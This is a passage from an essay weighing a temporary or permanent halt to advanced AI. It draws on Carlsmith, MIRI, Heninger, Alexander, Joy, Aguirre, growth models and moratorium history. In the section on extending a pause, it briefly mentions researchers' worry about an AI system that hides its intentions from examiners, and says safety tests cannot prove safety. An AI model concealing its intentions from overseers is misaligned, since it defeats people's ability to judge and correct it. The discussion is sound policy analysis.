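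The MIRI researchers who proposed the treaty are much less hopeful than Carlsmith about automating alignment research. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to build or trust. If so, Carlsmith's approach could use up the available time without making the next stage safe. But a halt that keeps researchers from working with advanced systems could greatly slow safety work if Carlsmith is right.

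Approval is also harder to organize between countries than within one. A domestic regulator can certify a company's system without building AI itself, as an aviation regulator certifies aircraft. Between rival countries, inspectors might need to see the technical secrets behind a new system, and some could pass them to their own governments. Carlsmith admits that this could keep rivals from cooperating on approvals. A simple ban avoids this problem because it involves no approvals, but that also means it provides no way to resume.

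He also warns against very high absolute standards for lifting restrictions, such as formal proof that AI is safe or an extremely broad consensus. He says some advocates talk as though restraint would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were 1 percent or less, no matter how slowly research was reducing it. But during a pause, humanity still faces pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce.

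Suppose research has brought the risk from AI down to 1 percent, and another year would lower it by only 0.02 percentage points. Suppose also that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, Carlsmith's rough figure, and that a safe superintelligence would remove most of that risk. Another year of waiting would then do more harm than good, but a rule requiring proof of safety would still keep the ban in place. Early in a pause, waiting could do more good than harm, because a year of research might cut a much larger risk by several percentage points. Carlsmith therefore thinks the decision should depend on the benefits and harms of further delay.

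Nobody can measure these risks to a fraction of a percentage point, and a company that wants approval can always argue that the next year of research would add little. A high fixed standard is harder to bargain down, but it is possible that no developer will ever meet it.

### How to stop and how to restart

Advocates of a halt often explain in detail how to stop AI but say little about how to start again. Carlsmith describes plans that propose only to work out the restart once the situation is stable, or to wait for "widespread scientific and public consensus". Tens of thousands of people signed a late 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Such a condition does not make clear who would decide that the consensus was broad enough.

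*What happens after we stop AI*, an article from the newsletter The Real AI, defends stopping AI before deciding what comes next. It compares this to putting out a house fire before checking for embers, finding out how the fire began, and deciding whether to turn the stove back on or keep living there. The article argues that everyone should have a say in what follows a halt, and that people who want very different roles for AI can still agree to stop. One commenter replied that stopping without a plan is bad policy when AI is already so widely used and so much money has gone into it.

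The comparison with a fire is persuasive about urgency. If catastrophe is close, governments shouldn't delay a halt until they have settled every detail of how it ends. But a homeowner can turn the stove back on without anyone's permission, whereas lifting a worldwide halt would require agreement among governments that joined for different reasons, and some of their citizens might never want AI development to resume. A coalition is easier to build if governments don't settle how the halt ends, but the halt may then be harder to lift. Barnett and Scher themselves ask which decisions governments must make before even a short pause to avoid locking in a bad course.

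Some advocates do plan for a restart. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries advancing slowly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like this a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Barnett and Scher would surely not call that justified confidence. Advocates who set a restart date have to accept whatever danger remains on that date, but those who call for a halt without one can leave the acceptable level of risk undecided.

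### What a halt has to achieve

Supporters of a temporary halt need to show that it would make AI safer. If researchers learn little during the halt, the danger will be much the same when development resumes. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty proposes using the time to research safe designs, strengthen international coordination and protect critical infrastructure. The last two could help even if alignment research stalled, but they would not make a superintelligence share human goals.

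Supporters of a halt must also show that it can end. Carlsmith thinks that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he expects restrictions to be too imperfect to prevent it forever. Supporters, however, do not want the halt to end because someone evades it. They need it to hold while AI is dangerous, and they need governments to be willing to lift it when the danger has fallen.

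The more dangerous AI is, the less sure supporters of a pause need to be that it will end. In the earlier calculation, where a pause halves the risk, if the danger of building now is 90 percent, pausing is better as long as the chance of lock-in is below about 82 percent. If the danger is 10 percent, the chance of lock-in must be below about 5 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore support a halt that may well never end, but someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous needs good evidence that governments would lift the halt before supporting it.

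## The case that stopping AI for good would be tolerable

Some people think humanity could live with a permanent halt to AI, so whether governments would ever lift a halt matters less to them. Some predict that everything else would carry on without AI and life would keep getting better. Others believe humanity was never obliged to become as powerful as it can. People can accept the prediction and still regret the lost future, or reject the obligation and still expect life without AI to be hard.

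### Heninger's boring future

In 2023 the researcher Jeffrey Heninger argued that an important technology can be stopped without anything dramatic happening, and gave American nuclear power as an example. Someone told in 1978 that Americans would not build another nuclear power plant until 2023 would probably guess that a disaster was coming, such as a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. (Heninger admits that the dates are a little unfair, since one long-delayed plant was finished in 2016.) In fact, regulation that kept tightening made new plants uneconomic, and other industries kept growing. Heninger thinks people who expect a halt to AI to end in death or dystopia are making the same mistake as that listener.

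He argues that rules stifling one industry need not hold back the others. He suspects that people around San Francisco overrate software because so much of the local economy depends on it, as someone in Detroit in 1950 might have overrated cars. By his figures, the whole information sector, including traditional media, makes up 5.5 percent of American output. He expects plenty of progress elsewhere and is especially excited about fusion and space settlement. His argument assumes that AI is one field among many, which others dispute.

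He also argues that one country's rules can halt a field almost everywhere. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and it depends on skilled people, capital, the rule of law and the hope of profit. A cluster crushed by regulation typically doesn't move abroad. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so governments can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop its spread. Heninger expects algorithms to improve far more slowly once money and talent have left the field, in answer to people who fear that better algorithms will eventually let anyone train a dangerous AI on a laptop.

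He doesn't think effective bans happen by default, and he accepts that they have drawbacks. Nuclear regulation probably slowed American growth, and he expects life without advanced AI to improve at an ordinary pace. But he thinks the median person will probably still be much wealthier in a hundred years. If that is right, our descendants would still have a decent future, though not the spectacular one they could have had.

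### Whether the rest of the world is safe enough

Heninger was answering, among others, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2023 that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance of humanity ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Alexander feared engineered pandemics most, followed by a mixture of economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism and falling birth rates. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and still thought short, well-designed pauses could help.

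Heninger agrees that these are real problems but thinks none carries close to a 50 percent chance of death or dystopia. For engineered pandemics, he cites Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 over the next century. He adds that it makes no sense to hurry AI for the sake of biosecurity if AI is more dangerous than synthetic biology. One reader checked the links Alexander had offered as evidence and found that they didn't support the idea of a collapse. In one of them, his own article on population, Alexander expected the world's population to still be growing slightly in 2100.

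OpenAI's Sam Altman had put the choice more starkly: people either make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". At Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance per century, the average wait would be a hundred million years. Heninger assumes that Altman's asteroid stands for every danger other than AI.

But the quiet decades after 1978 cannot settle the dispute, because a world facing Alexander's 50 percent risk per century would still have had a 73 percent chance of getting from 1978 to 2023 unharmed.

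In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) has since offered what he calls "fake numbers" for a 30-year pause, giving a 5 percent chance each to humanity destroying itself with biological weapons, with nuclear weapons and through social decline. He still thinks such a pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might end sooner. His numbers are much worse for a permanent ban. The table assumes that each estimate stays constant over time.

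| Estimate of danger from other causes | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Time until the danger adds up to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 1 in 30 per century, engineered pandemics only | 97 percent | 71 percent | About 660 years |
| Alexander: 5 percent from each of three causes every 30 years | 60 percent | Under 1 percent | Just over 40 years |

The last column uses Alexander's figure of 20 percent for the danger from AI. If advanced AI carried that risk once and then removed the other dangers, the risk built up under a ban would exceed the risk it avoided after four decades by his estimate of the other dangers, and after more than six centuries by Ord's.

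Heninger replies that people can reduce these risks themselves, through better biosecurity, economic growth and the spread of democracy. That seems reasonable for a century or two. Over thousands of years, a ban would be safe only if these risks fell a great deal, and nobody knows whether people could reduce them that much without advanced AI.

### Tyranny and the fifty-year record

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, doubts that governments could agree on a worldwide pause. If they did, she thinks the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. She refers readers to other essays for the argument, including Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*.

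Heninger answers that governments and public opinion have held back several frightening technologies without a world police state. Even Alexander, despite his pessimism, called it silly to worry about world dictatorship here, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work.

This answer is weaker for longer pauses. Heninger says that most of his historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. He considers that useful for thinking about a pause of 100 years, but has much less evidence about 1,000. He doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation. He thinks an institution survives if it lasts one generation and the next generation then becomes convinced that it is worth keeping. Force won't save it if even the elite stop believing in it, which is how he explains the Soviet collapse, though he admits that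 this explanation is oversimplified.

A thousand-year ban would then need the support of thirty or forty successive generations. That sounds much less oppressive than lock-in, though it depends on how each generation is persuaded. People would also be persuaded under Bostrom's "permafrost", in which nobody dares to say anything good about AI. Heninger makes a good case that a century-long stop would be tolerable, and a much weaker one for a permanent stop.

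### Joy's call to relinquish knowledge

The best-known defence of giving up technologies for good is a 2000 article in Wired by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He also thought a small group could use these technologies to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require.

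Joy argued for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He rejected the alternatives of fleeing to space and building defensive shields. Fleeing would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow. Shields could be as harmful as the things they were meant to stop. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet, for example, might attack living things. He acknowledged that verifying relinquishment would require inspecting commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

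He also argued that people would lose less than they feared. He wrote that our material needs are limited and that near-immortality is only one of many possible utopias. He cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the pursuit of knowledge is the key to happiness, and hoped people would find creative outlets other than perpetual economic growth. Still, he said this growth had largely been a blessing for several hundred years, and he approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, provided people developed it carefully.

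The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and that society should rely on ethical guidelines and oversight. Max More called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Both objections are about whether relinquishment could work. Even if it couldn't, Joy could still be right about what people need.

A bigger difficulty is knowing in advance what to give up. Joy thought it quite likely that the breakthrough behind "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, would come by 2020, but it did not. If the world had followed his advice, it would have given up a branch of science over a danger that did not arrive when he expected, and it might never have learned that his timing was wrong.

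### Aguirre's tools without AGI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre asks people to give up much less. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but narrow and weak. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre would allow systems like these and, with more care, systems that combine two of the properties. He would forbid systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three.

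He proposes enforcing this with caps on computing, initially 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for any model and 10²⁰ per second while it runs. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would need a license and would be liable for any harm, even without fault. They could avoid the strictest liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

Aguirre thinks humanity would lose "surprisingly little". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. Medical researchers with tools like that could do much of what people hope AGI will do for them. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models no larger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

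The line is hard to maintain, as Aguirre admits. Improving any one of the properties tends to improve the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. When he wrote, autonomy lagged behind the other properties. General-purpose models now carry out long tasks by themselves, so a government adopting his plan might have to withdraw products that people already use.

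He calls slower progress against disease and ageing "a real cost". But he argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas rushing could kill everyone. "Almost everyone" is an overstatement if the wait is long, because many people now alive would die before it ended.

The stop Aguirre proposes could eventually end. He says humanity might later build controllable AGI, or even decide to let machines run the world, once it understands AI deeply and has discussed the choice globally. He claims people could live well under the limits for as long as that takes.

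### Whether humanity owes itself maximum power

Other writers deny that there would be any loss to make up for. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, recalls that Ludwig Wittgenstein considered the modern obsession with progress deluded and culturally catastrophic. Read thinks the fantasy of endless technological progress might become the greatest existential risk. He cares a great deal about the distant future, and in *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed ‘long-termism’* he asks what the world will be like in a thousand years, after most of its ice has melted. But he objects to treating humanity's supposed long-term potential as what really matters.

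A defender of a permanent ban on AI has in mind a long future that is good without being glorious. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes longtermists as believing that humanity will either destroy itself or "realise a glorious future", which leaves out this possibility.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* replies that longtermists need not favour space settlement, total utilitarianism or radical changes to human nature, and that they disagree among themselves about technological development. This fair correction helps the case for tolerating a ban, because someone can care about the far future without wanting as much technology as possible.

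According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) holds that communities' present needs should guide technology, rather than markets, hype or what is technically possible. By that standard, superintelligence should not be built just because it is possible. But a community whose children were dying of an incurable disease might well ask for it.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) questions whether general intelligence is obviously valuable, since each major ability it brings can also cause a catastrophe. It accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be valuable whether or not they help a species survive. The argument supports caution about AGI, but it is also a reason not to feel safe under a ban, because humans would still have the intelligence it considers dangerous.

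These views face the same democratic objection that Cremer and Kemp raised against techno-utopians. Scepticism about growth is a minority position too, and many people in poor countries would reject it. A permanent ban would also bind people not yet born, so a generation content with what it has could deny its grandchildren something they would badly want. Joy's proposal is especially open to this objection, because people forbidden to acquire the knowledge cannot judge well whether they need it.

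Defenders of a ban can reply that building superintelligence would constrain later generations at least as much, since they might be unable to switch it off. They can also argue, as Heninger does, that each generation will decide whether to keep the ban. Both replies work only if later generations can lift the ban. That favours Aguirre's limits over Joy's, because a society that kept studying AI and building tools would retain much of the knowledge it needed to reverse the decision.

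## Would halting AI halt technology in general?

Matthew Barnett, a critic of pausing AI, compares it to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one technology among many, but many later inventions came to depend on it. Supporters of a pause often say they support technology in general but make an exception for AI because of its dangers. Barnett thinks this will become less believable as AI accounts for more of economic growth. He argues that, according to simple growth models, AI able to replace human labor would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. Nearly all innovation would then come from AI, so stopping AI would be like stopping technology itself. If so, Heninger was wrong to treat AI as one field among many.

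Barnett's conclusion doesn't follow from the growth figures alone. Suppose AI raises the growth of income per person from 2 percent a year to 20 percent. AI then accounts for nine-tenths of growth, but halting it would return growth to 2 percent, provided people could still do the research they did before. At that rate, income per person would be about seven times as high after a century. A halt to AI would stop technology in general only if growth without AI faded or people lost the ability to manage without AI.

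The history of electricity suggests how growth might fade without AI. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes AI as a possible "general purpose technology", one with many uses that raises productivity throughout the economy, like steam and electricity. Yet US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for the last 150 years, so electricity did not make growth ten times faster. It may have kept growth from slowing as improvements to older technologies ran out. AI could be needed for the same reason, even if Barnett's explosive growth never comes. The full effects of earlier technologies took time to appear, so a ban on electricity might have seemed to do little economic harm for decades after 1880, and Kishtainy expects AI's full effects to take time too.

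### Why growth may need ever more researchers

In the standard economic model, technology improves because people discover ideas. A common version sets the growth rate of technology at θ*L*/*A*^β, where *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For growth to stay steady, *L* has to grow β times as fast as *A*. Researchers can't make up a rising share of the population forever, so in the long run their number grows only as fast as the population. Long-run growth in technology therefore equals population growth divided by β.

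Computer chips are a good example of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doubling still took about two years, but only because the industry employed so many more researchers. With the original number, it would have taken about 36 years.

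Their estimates imply that β is roughly 3 for the American economy as a whole. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by only a third of a percent a year in the long run. Actual growth has been faster because the number of researchers has risen much faster than the population, which cannot continue indefinitely.

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) points out that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average. If the whole world followed, standard models predict that living standards would level off while the population gradually vanished. Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the paper calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario and contrasts it with an "Expanding Cosmos" in which both population and living standards keep growing.

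Living standards level off because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research in total. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to about a hundred years of work at today's level. The table shows the effect if β is 3, technology initially improves by 2 percent a year, and living standards rise in step with technology.

| Population | Living standards after 100 years (today = 1) | After 1,000 years | Upper limit |
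|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 1 percent a year | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Shrinks 1 percent a year, but with four times as many researchers from the start | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Stays constant | 1.9 | 3.9 | None |
| Grows 1 percent a year | 2.2 | 51 | None |

The last row is unrealistic on one planet, since it would mean about 22,000 times as many people after a thousand years. The first row shows a plateau that would occur without any ban. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, living standards in a world with a shrinking population would still stop rising at about seven times today's level.

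Jones also finds that the world can become trapped if it waits too long to adopt the best policy. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* explains that once the population shrinks too far, growth becomes too hard to seem worth the effort. This conclusion depends on a planner who cares about average wellbeing and gives less weight to the future, and many longtermists would therefore reject it.

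With AI, research could keep growing even if the population didn't. If AI systems could do everything a researcher does, the number of researchers would depend on the number of chips. If the number of chips grew by 30 percent a year, technology would grow by about 10 percent a year in the long run. The extra income could then pay for more chips, which might speed up growth further.

The best argument for Barnett's conclusion is that a permanent ban would leave humanity dependent on human researchers, whose numbers may fall. But even if the world's population began to shrink by 1 percent a year today, it would take about 900 years to fall from eight billion to one million. A pause of a few decades would delay growth but contribute little to this kind of stagnation.

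### What AI already adds to science

Mathematics is the field that best fits Barnett's prediction so far. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. The same analysis, as quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), found that 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. A halt that also removed existing models would return mathematics to a far slower pace.

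The hundreds of mathematical proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 have done little for the rest of technology so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications. But he argued that progress in mathematics eventually leads to progress in science and technology, and he expected some of the new ideas to have practical value once people understood them.

It is also unclear whether mathematics can keep up this pace. Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, distinguishes a single jump from compound growth. If AI replaced every lawyer by 2030, for example, it couldn't replace them all again in 2031. He suspects that once AI has solved the problems mathematicians now find interesting, progress will again depend on people finding new ones. AI would have to keep opening up new fields for a ban to prevent as much progress as Barnett thinks.

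In the laboratory sciences, the gains look much smaller. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a forty-hour week. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

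The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and because they were recruited through online panels, it may include too many keen users of AI. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, carried out the study with MIT FutureTech, but a company hoping to show that AI transforms science would have little reason to invent the bottleneck.

Bottlenecks can severely limit what faster thinking achieves. If experiments take up half the time of a research project, the project would finish only twice as fast even if AI made everything else instantaneous. Automated laboratories could help, but the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that they can carry out only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

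A randomized trial supports this more cautious view. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to its coding agent, which writes and runs programs by itself. After six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Papers often take years, so an increase may still come.

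Anthropic's researchers expect much larger gains. Their study *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions and sets out scenarios for faster discovery. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, and later AI might multiply scientific output by as much as 16. Laboratory work would limit the gains in biology and chemistry.

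AI currently dominates progress in one field and helps with parts of the work in many others. Heninger's view fits most of science in 2026 better than Barnett's does, but that could change quickly if AI and robots learned to run experiments.

### How growth could continue under a ban

Most proposals for a halt would leave existing AI in use and let people build specialized systems, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and the scientists they surveyed used such models about as much as coding assistants. But specialized and general-purpose AI work best together. Scientists use specialized models for predictions in their own fields, and general-purpose models for analysis, programming and writing. A ban on better general-purpose models would therefore make specialized ones somewhat less useful, even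 if it left them legal.

A frozen model can also keep improving the economy as people find new uses for it. One reader replied to Barnett that if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year, largely through robots. Barnett was very skeptical. He pointed out that many pause proposals would restrict the supply of advanced chips, which companies also need to train robots. He conceded that such limits would slow robotics less than language models, because a shortage of data holds robotics back more.

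Whether a freeze leads to stagnation depends partly on how capable AI is when it begins. If AI can only assist researchers, a freeze leaves them with a one-time boost. In the table's shrinking world, permanently doubling every researcher's output would raise the limit on living standards from 1.9 times today's level to about 2.4. But if the frozen systems could already do all of a researcher's work, people could keep adding copies, and growth could continue without better AI. A later freeze would therefore be less likely to end in stagnation, though advocates of an early halt would reply that systems this capable may be too dangerous to build.

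Better education and more laboratories in poorer countries would also add human researchers, since many talented people there never get the chance to do research. The table shows that quadrupling the number of researchers would help a great deal for a century or more, but it wouldn't prevent a plateau if the population kept shrinking. Human enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares favor for other reasons, would have a similar effect if it happened once. If each generation could enhance the next one further, growth might continue for much longer.

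A recovery in birth rates would address the cause directly. Jones's 2022 slides give averages of 1.7 children per woman in high-income countries and 1.8 in the United States, so rates would not have to rise far to stop the population from shrinking. Nobody knows how to raise them reliably, but a plateau requires birth rates to fall for hundreds of years, and forecasting that is extremely speculative.

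### Which restrictions would threaten general progress

Disclosure requirements, audits and short waits before a release would hardly affect research in other fields. A cap on the size of new models would do little harm to that research at first if scientists could keep using existing models. The harm would grow over time, especially if AI would otherwise have learned to do whole research projects.

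Broad limits on computing would do more harm, because weather forecasting, robotics and drug design also need chips. A ban on publishing better algorithms would too, if regulators defined it loosely enough to cover other kinds of software. Withdrawing AI that scientists already rely on would do the most damage. Some scientists may have stopped practising the skills they would need without it, although a society that had managed without AI before could presumably retrain them.

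A permanent ban would threaten technology in general if three things were true: human research eventually stops producing advances, AI could replace it, and the ban covers the AI systems capable of replacing it. The first depends mostly on birth rates over centuries. Economists can test the second much sooner, by checking whether AI increases the number of working drugs, materials and machines as well as the number of hypotheses. They could also check whether progress per researcher starts to rise, reversing the decline that Bloom and colleagues found.

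Studies of how AI affects programmers' productivity are becoming harder to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower in early 2025. When they tried again with newer tools, many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) concludes that the new data probably understate how much AI helps.

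Comparing scientists who use the newest models with scientists who keep older ones would be more informative about the effects of a freeze than a comparison with scientists who have no AI, and volunteers might be easier to find. If the two groups achieved about the same over several years, a cap on new models would do little harm to science. The brief withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models accidentally created a similar comparison, but it ended long before most research projects could have shown a difference.

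## Do temporary restrictions become permanent?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose an indefinite pause on advanced AI, meaning systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He counted a pause as indefinite if legal restrictions delayed such systems by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market and had no fixed, predictable end date. A halt that governments lifted after fifteen years would count if nobody could have said at the start when it would end. Barnett also considered a pause so long that nobody ever builds advanced AI, but he did not find it particularly plausible. His estimate is therefore mainly a forecast of long delay, with only a small part of the probability assigned to a permanent halt.

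He saw three routes to such a pause. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done for human cloning. They could adopt a short pause and keep extending it. Or they could make the rules so strict that nobody manages to comply, which is roughly how he sees American nuclear power. Three years later no major power has taken any of these routes with AI, although calls for a halt have grown louder, as he expected. Repeated extension matters most for people who want a temporary halt, because they could get the law they asked for and still end up with a ban.

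### Why officials might keep extending a pause

Barnett expected extensions mainly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. Many researchers worry about a system that hides its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Barnett doubted that companies required to rule that out before a release could do so within six months, or perhaps even within decades.

Safety tests are of limited help in deciding when to lift a restriction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time. Even ten passes in a row would be only about three times as likely for the safer system. Such tests can reveal that a system is very dangerous but can't prove that one is safe,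 so a law that requires proof of safety could stay in force indefinitely. A law that requires only a tolerable level of risk might not.

A pause would also create groups that benefit from it. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, the economist Scott Wallsten argues that provisional policies produce organized interests faster than evidence. Companies invest under the new rules and officials settle into routines, while good data take years to arrive. By then people are asking who would lose if the policy changed. His example is the American telecoms regulator's scheme to let commercial users share radio frequencies with the military. Commissioners called it an experiment. More than a decade later, the opposing sides still could not agree on how to measure success, and companies that had invested under the existing rules warned the regulator not to change them.

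An AI pause would benefit inspectors, firms that certify compliance, makers of approved models who would no longer face newer competitors, and workers whose jobs better AI would threaten. Barnett thought people with such motives might take over a pause that others had started for safety. But companies that the pause kept from building would organize too. In Wallsten's account, organized groups on both sides lead to endless bargaining over details, and the telecoms regulator did rewrite its scheme in 2018. A pause that went the same way might gradually gain exemptions instead of staying unchanged. Wallsten's essay also describes provisional programs that ended, either because they never gained strong enough defenders or because officials moved the beneficiaries to another arrangement.

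Computing would keep getting cheaper during a pause. According to Barnett, its price has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, the same budget would buy 10 to 32 times as much computing after a ten-year pause, and better algorithms would let developers do more with it. If they could suddenly use all of it, AI might make many years' progress in a few months. Officials who expected this might extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger. They could avoid this by raising the limit on computing in small steps, or by restricting chip production as well. Cheaper computing also makes a ban easier to evade, so a longer pause would be harder to enforce.

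Expertise would shrink as engineers retired or found other work. That would slow a restart and leave fewer of the people most likely to campaign for one. The loss might be slower in AI than in other industries if existing models stayed in use, because companies would still need people to run them, although running a model gives little practice in training a new one.

### How a launch date can keep moving

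Even people who sincerely intend to end a pause might never do it. Bostrom suggests one cause could be hyperbolic discounting, the habit of giving immediate downsides far more weight than distant ones, as when someone plans to swim but balks at the cold water.

Suppose that launching superintelligence causes 10 units of harm at once and 15 units of benefit a year later, and that officials divide the value of anything *t* years away by 1 + *t*. The benefit of launching today is worth only 7.5 to them, so they don't launch. They schedule a launch in ten years instead, because from today the harm counts for about 0.9 and the benefit for 1.25. When the ten years are up, the harm counts for 10 and the benefit for 7.5 again, so they choose a new date. Officials who discounted the future at a constant yearly rate would not reverse their decision like this.

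Bostrom points out that a delay can also be renewed indefinitely when nobody is inconsistent. In his example, the people in charge are always healthy fifty-year-olds, who benefit from waiting twenty years for safer AI. Twenty years later they are seventy and ready to launch, but a new group of fifty-year-olds now makes the decision and also prefers to wait. The launch is postponed each time, against the wishes of the old and the sick, who have the most to lose from waiting.

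Postponement can continue only if each new group still finds the wait worthwhile. If research has already made AI fairly safe, or has stopped making it safer, waiting another twenty years would add little safety. Bostrom also thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant developer or government, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

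### Evidence from close referendums

The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, studied how long policies last in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Popular laws probably last longer than unpopular ones, so counting old laws would not show whether passing a law makes a lasting difference. He therefore looked at more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is about as popular as one that wins 49.5 percent, so any large difference in what later happens to them probably comes from the result itself.

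When a referendum was close, passing it raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed were also in force, having passed at some later point. If voters and legislators regularly reconsidered old decisions, the two groups would have ended up in much the same position. Smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

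Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. He found no sign that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that having a policy in place created support for it. This counts somewhat against Wallsten's mechanism, since a study of 800 policies is better evidence than a study of one radio scheme, although the two studies covered different kinds of policy.

These figures give reason to worry that a bad ban would not be repealed soon. Suppose an AI ban had a 20 percent chance of repeal each century, about the rate at which the narrow winners disappeared, and other dangers carried a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe each century. The catastrophe would then come before repeal about one time in five.

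There are good reasons not to apply the study so directly. Most laws that voters approve have no end date, so the results show how seldom laws are repealed, not how often governments renew one that is about to expire. A pause with an end date would tend to expire if people stopped paying attention to it. Freitas-Groff also found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract interest after the vote, and AI is unlikely to fade from public attention. A country that restricts AI may also fear that a rival power will overtake it, which an American state doesn't have to fear when it passes a referendum. Finally, most of the proposals that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later, so a government that narrowly rejects AI limits may go without them for a long time.

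### Four moratoria and how they turned out

Past moratoria that officials presented as temporary, or open to review, are a closer comparison, though there are few of them.

| Moratorium | Start | Intended length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear reactors | March 2011 | Three months | The reactors never restarted, and the country's last three closed in April 2023 |
| Commercial whaling | Vote in 1982, in effect from the 1985–86 season | Review by 1990 at the latest | Never lifted, but Norway, Iceland and Japan resumed hunting |
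| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Until the government had a new policy | Lifted in December 2017, followed by a new pause in May 2025 |
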